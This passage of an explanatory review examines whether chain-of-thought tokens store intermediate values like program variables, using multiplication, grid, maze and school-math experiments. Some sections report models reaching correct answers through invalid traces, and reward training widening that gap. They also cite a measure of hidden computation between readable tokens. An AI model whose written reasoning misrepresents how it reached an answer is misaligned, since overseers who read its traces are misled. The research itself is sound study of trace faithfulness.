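# Do chain-of-thought tokens work like program variables?

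## The claim and the two problems used to test it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before it gives an answer. For instance, a model asked to multiply 3773 by 6821 may write out the long multiplication line by line before giving the product. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) proposes that the tokens, or pieces of text, in such a chain work like variables in a computer program: each holds a value that later steps use, and changing that value changes the result. The paper tests the idea on a small model with two kinds of problem, long multiplication and finding the best path through a grid of numbers.

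### How a model produces its steps

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Zhu and colleagues used one of the Qwen models. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that these models split every number into single digits. A carry of 2 is therefore one token, and the product 25735633 is eight.

The model generates each new token with one forward pass, a single run through a fixed stack of layers. The model in these experiments, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, has 28 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to its developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2024). At every token position, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of 1,536 numbers according to *Beyond Importance* (2026). Through a mechanism called attention, a layer can also use what the layer beneath it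 computed at earlier positions, which is how the model uses text it has already written. After the last layer, the model picks a token and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts at the first layer.

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A number first computed in one of the top layers comes too late for a calculation that still needs many layers, and the model can only get it back to the bottom layers by writing it as a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a formal measure of how much sequential work a model can do between one readable token and the next.

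*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person must work out again anything that isn't on the board. The comparison holds even though real systems cache earlier hidden states to save time, because the model could recompute the whole cache from the tokens.

### The hypothesis

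The idea of having a model write out intermediate steps predates the 2025 paper. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the steps of an addition, including the carries, in what they called a scratchpad. They also trained a model to trace Python programs by writing out the local variables and their values after each line of code. On simple synthetic programs, this raised the share of correct results from 20% to 41.5%. They attributed this to the model's ability to store its intermediate state in the scratchpad and refer back to it.

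Better answers alone don't establish that explanation. Every extra token also gives the model one more forward pass through all its layers, whatever the token means, as the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) points out. A model could in principle profit from the extra passes and ignore the numbers it had written. To tell these possibilities apart one needs a more specific claim, and the hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues breaks down into three parts that an experimenter can test:

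1. The trace (the text of one chain of thought, from first token to last) stores intermediate values, meaning numbers that the model computes on the way to the answer.
2. Later steps read those values from the trace. The model does not quietly work them out again from the question.
3. Overwriting a value changes what follows, and changes it in the way that correct arithmetic on the new value would.

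They add a corollary to the first part. If the tokens matter because they store values, the form of those values shouldn't matter much, and a vector might work as well as a string of digits. They also hedge the third part, calling the values "partially mutable". The paper's title states the claim without qualification, but its abstract says the tokens "may function like variables".

The analogy is loose in one respect. A program can replace a variable's old value, but a model can only add to its trace, so outdated numbers stay there. In part three, a researcher does the overwriting by editing the trace and letting the model continue from that point. This kind of deliberate change is called an intervention.

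The claim also does not imply that a trace is an explanation, because a variable holds a result and the text may not show the work that produced it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number follows from all the earlier ones. A process that computes the sequence needs the earlier numbers to continue, but a reader could not be sure of the formula from the list.

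### Long multiplication

The first test problem is the multiplication of two numbers of several digits by the school method. One takes the digits of the second number from right to left, multiplies the whole first number by each of them, and adds up the resulting partial products. Within each partial product one again goes from right to left. If *a* is the current digit of the first number and *b* the current digit of the second, each step is

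x = a × b + carry  
digit = x mod 10  
new carry = ⌊x / 10⌋

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10 and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The carry starts at 0 for each partial product. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the last two formulas the wrong way round, and it adds an entry to the list of partial products after every digit instead of after every row. The example traces follow the correct method.)

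In the paper's own example, 3773 × 6821, the third digit from the right of 6821 is an 8 in the hundreds place, so the third partial product is 3773 × 800:

| Product of the digits | Carry coming in | x | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 2 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 5 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 | 3 |

The last carry and the four digits, read from the bottom up, give 30184, and appending the two zeros of 800 gives 3018400. The other three partial products are 3773, 75460 and 22638000. The trace then adds the four products one at a time: 3773 + 75460 = 79233, 79233 + 3018400 = 3097633, and 3097633 + 22638000 = 25735633.

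The trace does not have a column for x. Its second line for this partial product is "7*8=56, digit 8, carry 5", where the digit is 8 because the 2 carried from the line above is added to 56. If someone changes that 2 to a 5, the hypothesis predicts that the model will read the new carry from the trace, so it should compute 56 + 5 = 61 and write digit 1, carry 6. If it continues consistently, it will reach a partial product of 3021400 and a final answer of 25738633. A model that ignores the written carry and recomputes it from 3 × 8 will still write digit 8. Without the change, both models would produce exactly the same trace.

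Some steps allow an easy shortcut, which is a way to reach the result without using the values written in the trace. For example, the trace works out the first partial product, 3773 × 1 = 3773, in four lines of digits and carries, but the model could copy 3773 from the question.

Even this explicit trace leaves out some values. The model writes each sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The 9 in 79233 depends on carries from the tens and hundreds columns, whose digits the model has not yet written. Those carries never appear in the trace, so any computation the model does with them happens in its hidden states.

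### The best path through a grid

The second problem starts from a grid of numbers. A path runs from the top left cell to the bottom right one, moving only right or down, and the task is to find the largest total that any such path can collect. A 5 × 5 grid has 70 paths. Dynamic programming, a general technique that solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and keeping their results, avoids listing them. It computes for each cell the best total of any path that ends there:

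DP[i][j] = max(DP[i−1][j], DP[i][j−1]) + W[i][j]

Here W[i][j] is the number in row *i* and column *j* of the grid, and DP[i][j] is the best total up to that cell. A path can enter a cell only from above or from the left, so DP[i][j] is the better of those two neighbours' totals plus the cell's own number. A neighbour outside the grid counts as 0.

These are the first two rows of an example from the paper, with the totals under the numbers:

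| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, row 1 | 15 | 5 | 59 | 62 | 22 |
| Best total, row 1 | 15 | 20 | 79 | 141 | 163 |
| Grid, row 2 | 41 | 61 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Best total, row 2 | 56 | 117 | 124 | 153 | 190 |

The first row has no cells above it, so its totals accumulate from left to right. In the second row, the first cell can only be reached from above, so its total is 15 + 41 = 56. The second cell adds 61 to the larger of 20 from above and 56 from the left, which gives 117. The third adds 7 to 117 from the left, which is larger than 79 from above, for a total of 124. In the fourth column, the total above is larger than the one on the left, 141 against 124, so the new total is 141 + 12 = 153. The fifth cell is also reached from above, and its total is 163 + 27 = 190. After three more rows, the total in the bottom right corner is 498,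 which is the answer.

The trace for this problem contains only the table of 25 totals. It leaves out the comparison between the two neighbours and the addition. A carry in the multiplication problem is used only in the next line, while a total here can be used to compute both the cell to its right and the cell below.

A changed value can also leave the final answer the same. The best path in this example goes down the left edge as far as the third row, so if someone lowered the 79 in the first row to 70, several nearby totals would drop but the answer would still be 498. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the new value. The researcher has to calculate what a correct program would output with the new value and compare the model's output with that.

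### Model, data and scoring

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B separately for each task, updating all of its parameters. For each problem size, such as four digits by four digits or a grid of four rows and five columns, they generated 100,000 random problems and used 90% for training and 10% for testing. They usually trained for one epoch, a single pass through the examples. For very small sizes, such as one digit by two, they listed every possible pair of numbers and trained for ten epochs.

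Only the final answer counted in testing, so a trace with a wrong carry in the middle was a success if the product at the end was right. Accuracy in these experiments therefore measures whether the model can solve the problem after training on a certain kind of trace. The interventions are needed to find out which written values the model relied on.

The two problems make good tests because every intermediate value is known. A short program can compute the correct number at each position in any trace, as well as the correct continuation after someone replaces a number with a false one. This leaves little doubt about what a token such as the 2 in "carry 2" is supposed to store.

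The drawback is that the training comes close to teaching the behaviour under test. The model saw tens of thousands of traces in one fixed layout, in which it needs the carry on one line to work out the digit on the next. If it learns to use that carry, this shows that a transformer (the standard type of language model, to which Qwen belongs) can treat tokens as variables, but not whether a general-purpose model does so when nobody has prescribed the layout. Zhu and colleagues note that such a model must first work out what sort of program a problem calls for. It is also much less clear in ordinary language which tokens hold a value. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain words seemed to help models recall commonsense knowledge, and such knowledge may affect later tokens without looking like a stored result.

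The researchers acknowledge two limitations. They have no theoretical proof of the claim, and they tested it on only two synthetic tasks with one model. They say they used synthetic tasks because intermediate results are hard to identify in real problem sets such as GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

Two of the three researchers ran into that difficulty in a later project, *CoLT* (Zhu and Sui, 2026). They trained another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to pack each reasoning step into a vector, which a separate decoder then turned into text. On a version of GSM8K with steps written as bare equations, such as 25/5=5, the model got 45.3% of the answers right, compared with 49.4% for ordinary written traces. MATH does not mark the boundaries between steps, so they cut its traces into blocks of four tokens. There the model got 2.12% right, compared with 9.71% for written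 traces. They suspect that the missing boundaries caused the poor result, since four neighbouring tokens in a MATH solution may not belong together.

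## Training on altered traces: which tokens can be removed or scrambled

Researchers can test which parts of a trace matter by changing the traces in a model's training data and measuring its accuracy afterwards. Zhu and colleagues first removed the trace entirely, fine-tuning the model on questions followed directly by the answer, and compared it with a version trained on full traces.

Without a trace, the model's accuracy on multiplication began to drop at three digits by three, and it failed completely on larger numbers. With a trace, its accuracy was close to perfect. On the grid problem too, only the model with a trace stayed accurate as the grids grew and required more totals.

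A fixed number of layers would produce this pattern. A model that has to answer immediately must compute the product's leading digit first, in a single forward pass, even though that digit can depend on carries from every other column.

The comparison can't show whether the trace helps through its content or through the extra computation, the two explanations that *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts. The full trace of a four-by-four multiplication both contains dozens of values and takes several hundred forward passes to write.

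### Removing the words

Zhu and colleagues next deleted the words from the multiplication traces and trained the model on what was left. Labels such as "digit" and "carry" went, and so did phrases such as "Add up partial results:". One line from the multiplication 3773 × 6821 changed like this:

| Version | Line in the trace |
|---|---|
| Full | 7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1 |
| Short | 7*2 4 1 |

The model did about as well with the short traces as with the full ones, and in some cases slightly better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a CoT mainly stores a sequence of intermediate results. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that the number of forward passes alone explains the benefit, because the short traces have about half as many tokens. That evidence isn't decisive, since the short traces still have well over a hundred tokens.

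The short trace in the example omits the product "=14" as well as the words, although the product is an intermediate value. The paper doesn't discuss this omission. In the full trace, the model can write 7*8=56 and then add a carry of 2 from the line above. In the short trace, it has to multiply, add the carry and pick out the last digit of 58 before it writes anything. It evidently learned to do this in one pass, so at least one kind of written value could be removed too.

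The short trace contains more than intermediate results, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as consisting purely of them. Each line still includes the two digits to multiply, each partial product still has a heading such as 3773*20, and the additions at the end remain as full equations. The model can use all of this to tell where it is in the procedure. A bare list of digits and carries might have worked less well, but the researchers didn't try one. They also didn't run a word-removal test on the grid problem, whose trace was already a plain table of numbers.

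Retraining also limits the conclusion, because the result shows that a model can learn to do without the words, not that an ordinary model ignores the words it writes. No version of the training data kept the words and deleted the numbers, which would have been the obvious comparison.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran a similar test on large reasoning models without retraining them. The models wrote ten traces for each of 30 math competition problems. The researchers then altered the finished traces, added the words "Thus, the answer is" and let the model complete the sentence. Masking every digit reduced accuracy to 0%, while masking every letter raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

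The experiment behind that contrast tests whether a model can find an answer in a trace, not whether it needs the earlier values to compute one. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so masking the digits hides the answer too, and the model had no room to work it out again. Shuffling the lines made almost no difference on these problems, as one would expect if the model was looking up a result. On programming problems, where the answer is a piece of code, the same shuffling lowered one model's accuracy from 55.9% to 46.3%.

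### Traces from the wrong problem

A cleaner way to remove the useful numbers is to pair each training problem with the trace of a different problem. The layout and typical length stay the same, but the values are unrelated to the question. If the model relies on stored values, its accuracy should drop sharply.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran this experiment on mazes and found that it did not. The task was to find a legal path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it considers, A* records the number of steps from the start and an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It always explores the cell with the smallest sum of these two numbers next. The trace lists every cell A* considers or explores, with both numbers, so it contains many intermediate values.

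The researchers trained three models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The first model's training data contained only the mazes and their solutions, the second's also included the correct A* traces, and the third's included traces swapped between mazes. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison on 50,000 mazes with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. "Familiar" mazes come from the same generator as the training data, and "corridor" mazes come from a different generator that produces long passages with few branches.

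| Model | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | Familiar | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small, from scratch | Corridor | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Corridor | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

The small models did as well when trained on swapped traces as on correct ones, and far better than when trained without traces. At test time, the model trained on swapped traces wrote out a search through a different maze, then solved the one it was given. When trained on a second kind of maze, which has loops and open areas, it scored much higher than the model trained on correct traces, with 89.1% against 56.2% on familiar mazes. A repeat with different starting parameters gave 86.8% against 64.9%.

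A smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes used mixtures of the two kinds of trace. As the share of swapped traces rose, accuracy first fell, then recovered to match or exceed the original model's. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning.

This is the strongest evidence against the variable hypothesis as a general explanation of why traces help. A trace about another maze contains none of the current maze's distances, so values stored in the text can't explain the rise from 10% to 83%.

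The Qwen3-8B results suggest a different conclusion, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent with the rest. The model needed no trace on familiar mazes, so it means little that swapped traces did no harm there. On corridor mazes, where the model had room to improve, only correct traces helped.

### School mathematics with checkable steps

Two members of the maze team, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, later took part in a similar study with a different outcome, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). It used iGSM, which generates artificial school mathematics problems. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), the number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. All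 arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

The traces look much like a program because each sentence gives a quantity a one-letter name and computes it from earlier ones, as in "so A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21". The example takes five operations and ends with 21 × 16 = 14 (the arithmetic is modular, and 336 leaves a remainder of 14).

Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. They used clean traces, swapped traces, and traces with a scrambled beginning, in which the tokens from the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences were shuffled together into one block. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of operations.

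| Training traces | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% of sentences scrambled | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% of sentences scrambled | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| None | 100.0 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 100.0 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

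Scores near 15% mean very little. A single zero in a chain of multiplications makes every later result zero, so always answering 0 would get about 15% right. Small differences at 23 operations also mean little, because two training runs on the same clean data differed by ten points.

The kind of trace hardly matters for problems with up to four operations. The swapped-trace model solved nearly all of them, although its traces were about canned peas and chicken wings, and the model with no trace solved all of them. These problems are short enough for a model to compute the answer in its layers without storing anything in text. The swapped-trace model still averaged 82% across the training range because that range contains many short problems. This average could easily be mistaken for evidence that the content of a trace is irrelevant.

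On longer problems, the content of the trace matters a great deal. At 15 operations, relevant traces raised accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8%, while irrelevant traces lowered it slightly compared with no trace. The irrelevant traces gave the model many extra forward passes, so extra computation alone did not help. This matches the multiplication results of Zhu and colleagues, where the model managed without a trace only when the numbers were small.

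The scrambled traces are harder to interpret. None of them is a readable derivation, yet with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model scored 74.9% at 15 operations, three times the score without a trace. A second training run gave 69.4%. In one example, two of the readable sentences after the scrambled block use B = 13 and K = 22, the correct values of two quantities that the block should have defined. In another, the model used 5 where it needed 19. Every later step was arithmetically correct, but the mistake carried through to a wrong final answer, as it would in a program that read the wrong variable.

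Puduppully and colleagues say these values come from the block, but the block no longer shows which number belongs to which name. The model may have recomputed them from the question or kept them in its hidden states. The mildest scrambling affects only one or two sentences of a 15-operation trace, and the model can easily do that much computation without writing, so recomputing is plausible there. Accuracy falls steadily as the scrambling gets heavier, which also fits recomputing.

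Wrong values also lower accuracy in more ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small general-purpose model, on GSM8K solutions with inserted errors. The model got 43.6% of test problems right in two attempts after training on correct solutions, but averaged 13.8% when every solution contained errors. That average includes training data with wrong final answers, which would hurt any model. Accuracy fell least when the steps were wrong but the final answer was right, though it still dropped as the share of such examples grew. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy to about 60%, whether the model had first been trained on clean or corrupted solutions.

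### Why the two studies may differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what makes a problem hard. Their harder problems need more sequential steps, while the unfamiliar mazes have a different structure within a grid of the same size. If so, trace content would matter only when the calculation is too long for a single forward pass.

This may explain why the studies' results differ on unfamiliar problems, but they also differ on familiar ones. Swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on mazes like those in training, but slightly lowered it on 15-operation problems, which were also within the training range.

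Qwen3-8B learned to solve 99.7% of the mazes directly, so the task doesn't require a written search. The small model may have scored 10% because it had trouble learning from solutions alone, and the swapped traces may have helped because they contain a lot of general information about neighbouring cells and distances. This explanation is a guess, because Qwen3-8B is about twenty times larger and, as Valmeekam and colleagues caution, could have seen maze problems before.

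The form of the answer could also matter. A path through a maze is a long list of positions, each of which records where the model has reached, so the solution can serve partly as a trace. An iGSM answer is a single number, so any intermediate information the model keeps in text has to go in the trace.

We don't yet know how a model trained on swapped traces performs as mazes get harder, and testing this would help to settle the question. Valmeekam and colleagues sorted mazes by the length of the search they require, and found that accuracy dropped from 67.8% to 16.2% on searches longer than those in training. But they ran this test only on a model trained on correct traces.

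### Useful traces and valid traces

Both studies distinguish a trace's usefulness from its validity. A trace is useful if writing it helps the model reach the right answer, and valid if its steps correctly derive that answer from the question. The scrambled iGSM traces are useful but not valid.

Models trained only on valid traces can still write invalid ones. In iGSM, a program can check whether each step uses the quantities the problem prescribes and gets the arithmetic right. For the model trained on clean data, Puduppully and colleagues found that 0.5% of correct answers followed invalid traces at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between accuracy and trace validity. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded one of their maze models for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace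 fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from such results that intermediate tokens improve performance, but that people shouldn't read them as a record of the model's reasoning.

Invalid traces don't refute the idea that models use tokens as variables, because a program with a bug still reads its variables. The iGSM errors support this. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of these traces had formal defects, mostly sentences that the checker could not parse, and none contained an arithmetic error. In 377 cases the trace was well formed but a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was usually still correct by luck. In 234 of these cases the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are far more common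 here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros.

They also make it impossible to tell from the text alone which number the model used. In one problem, the model should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs, but its trace added 7 to the number of the owl's cells. Both were 0, so the result was 7 either way.

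## Overwriting a stored value and following the result

To find out which written numbers a trained model actually uses, Zhu and colleagues edited the traces of their finished models, working with four-by-four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 grids. Each trial went as follows:

1. The model solves a test problem and writes its full trace.
2. The researchers pick one number in the trace at random and replace it with a different number of the same length. If it has several digits, they keep the first one, so the false value stays roughly the right size.
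3. They delete everything after the false number, because later lines contain results based on the old one.
4. The model continues from there and gives an answer.
5. They compare the answer with a simulation that applies the correct procedure to the false value. If the two match, the trial is a success.

In one successful trial, the trace included the partial product 8493 × 7. The first line is 3 × 7 = 21, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 2. The researchers changed this carry to 4. The next line starts from 9 × 7 = 63, and adding 4 instead of 2 gives 67 instead of 65. That changes the digit from 5 to 7 but leaves the new carry at 6, so the other digits stay the same. The model wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

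### Where the edits failed

The multiplication model matched the simulation in 7,383 of 9,999 trials.

| Outcome | What happened | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The answer matched the simulation | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Shortcut error | The model skipped the written digits in an easy multiplication | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Addition error | The model added the partial products incorrectly | 767 | 7.7% |
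| Reconstruction error | A partial product did not match the digits written above it | 496 | 5.0% |
| Miscellaneous | Other errors | 56 | 0.6% |
| Copying error | A partial product did not appear correctly in the addition | 6 | 0.1% |

A shortcut error occurred in the partial product 7967 × 1000. The researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, and the model used the 9 to compute the next digit. If this was the carry from the first line, the next line would be 6 + 9 = 15, and the partial product should be 8057000. But at the end of the row, the model wrote 7967000, apparently copying 7967 from the question and ignoring the digits it had just computed.

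The training data did not discourage this shortcut, because copying and collecting the digits give the same number in a correct trace. In random four-digit problems, about 18% of the rows multiply by 0 or 1, so no more than about 18% of the edits should have landed in such rows. Since 12.9% of all trials ended in a shortcut error, the model probably used the shortcut in most of the rows that allowed it.

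The other failures are weaker evidence about whether the model read the false value, because a model can use a false partial product and still add wrongly. But the model was almost always right on unedited problems, so the edits must have caused most of the 767 addition errors. One possible reason is that changing a partial product in the line that lists the numbers to add leaves the original a few lines above, and the model may mix the two.

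Some of the successes are also weak evidence. The edits could fall on the last line of the trace, "The final result is: …", after which the model only has to repeat the number. Small models tend to do that even when the earlier steps lead to a different answer. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* with correct GSM8K solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with about 1% for a model with 32 billion. Zhu and colleagues don't give separate results for each kind of edit, so it isn't clear how much these easy cases raised the total.

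### Edits to the grid problem

Edits succeeded clearly more often in the grid problem than in multiplication. This makes sense because only the first total in the table can be copied from the question.

The paper's 5 × 5 example, whose answer is 498, can illustrate what an edit should do, although the experiment used smaller grids. The second total in the second row is 117. The cell below it uses the larger of two totals, 117 from above and 154 from the left. If someone changes the 117 to 167, the cell should use 167, which is 13 more than 154. The cell lies on the best path, so the final answer should rise by 13, to 511. If someone changes the 117 to 120 instead, the cell should still use 154, and the answer should stay at 498.

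Edits that should leave the answer unchanged may inflate the success rate on grids. In the example, 16 of the 25 totals lie off the best path, and lowering any of them leaves the answer at 498. If the researchers compared only the final answers, they would count such an edit as a success even if the model ignored it.

### Models without this training

The fine-tuned model's training traces contained no mistakes, so it had no examples of noticing an error and correcting it. A general-purpose model can respond to a false number in other ways, such as correcting it.

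Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose model. They took problems the model had answered correctly, changed a number in one step, deleted the later steps and let the model continue. On GSM8K, only 3.9% of the edits led to a wrong answer. On harder multistep arithmetic, 64.5% did. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were about 12% and 78%. Whether they added 1 to the number or doubled it made little difference.

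Jia and Mu conclude that a trace starts to determine the answer when a task is hard for the model. Similarly, Puduppully and colleagues found that the content of the trace mattered only in longer calculations when they tested artificial school problems. But a wrong answer after an edit is weaker evidence than an answer that matches a simulation, because an edit can confuse a model that never uses the false number.

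A second study of GSM8K found much larger effects. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution containing one false result, such as "9 * 4 = 15" in a problem about a video game player who has joined nine groups of four. A model that uses the 15 will answer 12 instead of 33. Such errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%, and large models' accuracy by much less.

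The two studies probably got such different results because they changed different numbers. Aravindan and Kejriwal always falsified the result of an equation, which later steps need. Jia and Mu could also change a number given in the question, judging by their example of a model that corrects itself with "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". Such an edit may leave the correct result in the trace, so the 3.9% doesn't show that Gemma ignores its written results on easy problems.

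### Reasoning models that notice the edit

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering, mostly recovered when their traces were disturbed. The study tested nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition problems that all of them had solved. The researchers cut each model's own trace at one of five points and altered what was left in one of seven ways. Six of these changed only the last step, for example by inserting random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. The model then wrote eight continuations. In most conditions, at least five of the eight were correct for nearly every problem. The smallest model recovered least well, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

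One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and set up the correct equation. Expressions of doubt like this became more common right after an edit, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

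The model can recover from an overwritten value because the question is still in its context. Any value in the trace ultimately comes from the question, so a model with enough room to write can derive the value again and compare the two results. The model may therefore revise a written value, whereas an ordinary program uses a variable's new value after someone changes it, unless the programmer has added a check. Recovery counts against the idea that later steps simply read values from the trace. It fits better with the idea that the trace stores values, since a model that finds an error writes down a corrected value and continues from there.

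These edits are also quite different from replacing a carry. Most of them add text the calculation doesn't need, such as a paragraph about the American Civil War, which the model can skip because the values from earlier steps are still in the trace. The steps that were meant to be wrong, which another language model wrote, are not always wrong. In the example printed in the paper, the step gives the three-digit number as 500 plus the original and as 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem statement.

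Paraphrasing was the edit that most consistently lowered accuracy. A language model reworded the trace up to the cut, keeping the content but removing most of the expressions of doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the paraphrase's confident style, checked themselves less and made more mistakes. Rewording should not affect a store of values, so the traces of these models seem to also prompt the model to check its work.

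### Changing hidden states instead of text

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the hidden states behind it. In activation patching, they run a model on two problems and copy hidden states from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first problem, those states carried information that the model used.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used this method in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* to find out when a model computes its intermediate values. Their problems look like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where B is a sub-answer needed for A. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a value from a hidden state. Before the trace began, probes on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could read B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the trace, both figures rose to nearly 100%. Patching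 states in the trace often changed the final answer, while patching states in the question had little effect. A depended on the most recent place where the trace stated the value of B. They concluded that models compute sub-answers while writing the trace and have not worked out the answer beforehand.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, retested this claim because probe results are hard to interpret. A probe that appears to read B may be reading the 2 and the 3, which determine B. A probe can also miss a value that is present. Merin could detect a digit from the question at the last token of a prompt by comparing prompts that differed only in that digit. An ordinary probe read the same digit correctly at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions.

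Part of the retest used traces in a short format, "b = 5, a = 6". At the token where the model had written b, Merin replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes b with the corresponding part from another problem. This changed the model's value for a in 81% of pairs, while replacing a random part of the same state had no effect. A variable would be expected to behave this way, but Merin calls the result "close to guaranteed" because the altered state belongs to the token that displays b. Merin ran this test mainly to confirm that the method can detect a value the model is using.

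The more informative test had no trace. The model had to answer directly, and the question was whether it worked out b silently and passed it along. Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. For instance:

| | Problem | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Second | a = 2 + b, b = 1 + 3 | 4 | 6 |

Merin replaced the first problem's hidden states with the second's, in every layer, at the five token positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If these states carry b, the model should now compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is the answer to neither problem. It did so in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the states at the digit that differs between the two equations (the 2 in "2 + 3"), the model gave the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs.

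So the model did not carry the sub-answer past its equation on its own. The digits in the question still affected the answer until layer 23 of 28, which suggests that the model computed the answer late, directly from those digits. In this task, a written b gives the model a stored value that it otherwise lacks.

Merin notes that in pairs with different answers, replacing the same five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. This is above zero but below the threshold set in advance, so the model may weakly carry the answer itself, or b together with the number added to it. A later check traced most of the effect to the equals sign just before the answer. Merin also cautions that the results cover only one kind of single-digit problem, and only problems that the one model tested answered correctly. The results are consistent with the claim by Kudo and colleagues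 about sub-answers, but they concern direct answers, so they can't show whether the model already holds b before it starts writing a trace.

### Whether a token's hidden state carries more than its text

A program variable contains only its value, but the hidden state at a token could contain much more, including plans for the rest of the solution. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K. They gave the models each question twice, first asking for step-by-step reasoning and then for only the final number. Then they copied the hidden state of a single token from the step-by-step reasoning into the end of the second prompt.

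For more than 99% of the questions, at least one such patch led to the correct answer, including many questions where the original trace had been wrong. But the researchers tried every token in about half of the layers, which allows more than 3,000 attempts for a trace of 200 tokens, and one success was enough. The average success rates, which the table shows for patches from different kinds of token, are therefore more useful than the 99% figure.

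| Token in the trace | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, such as "eats" | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Person or thing, such as "ducks" | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Result of an equation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Number going into an equation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

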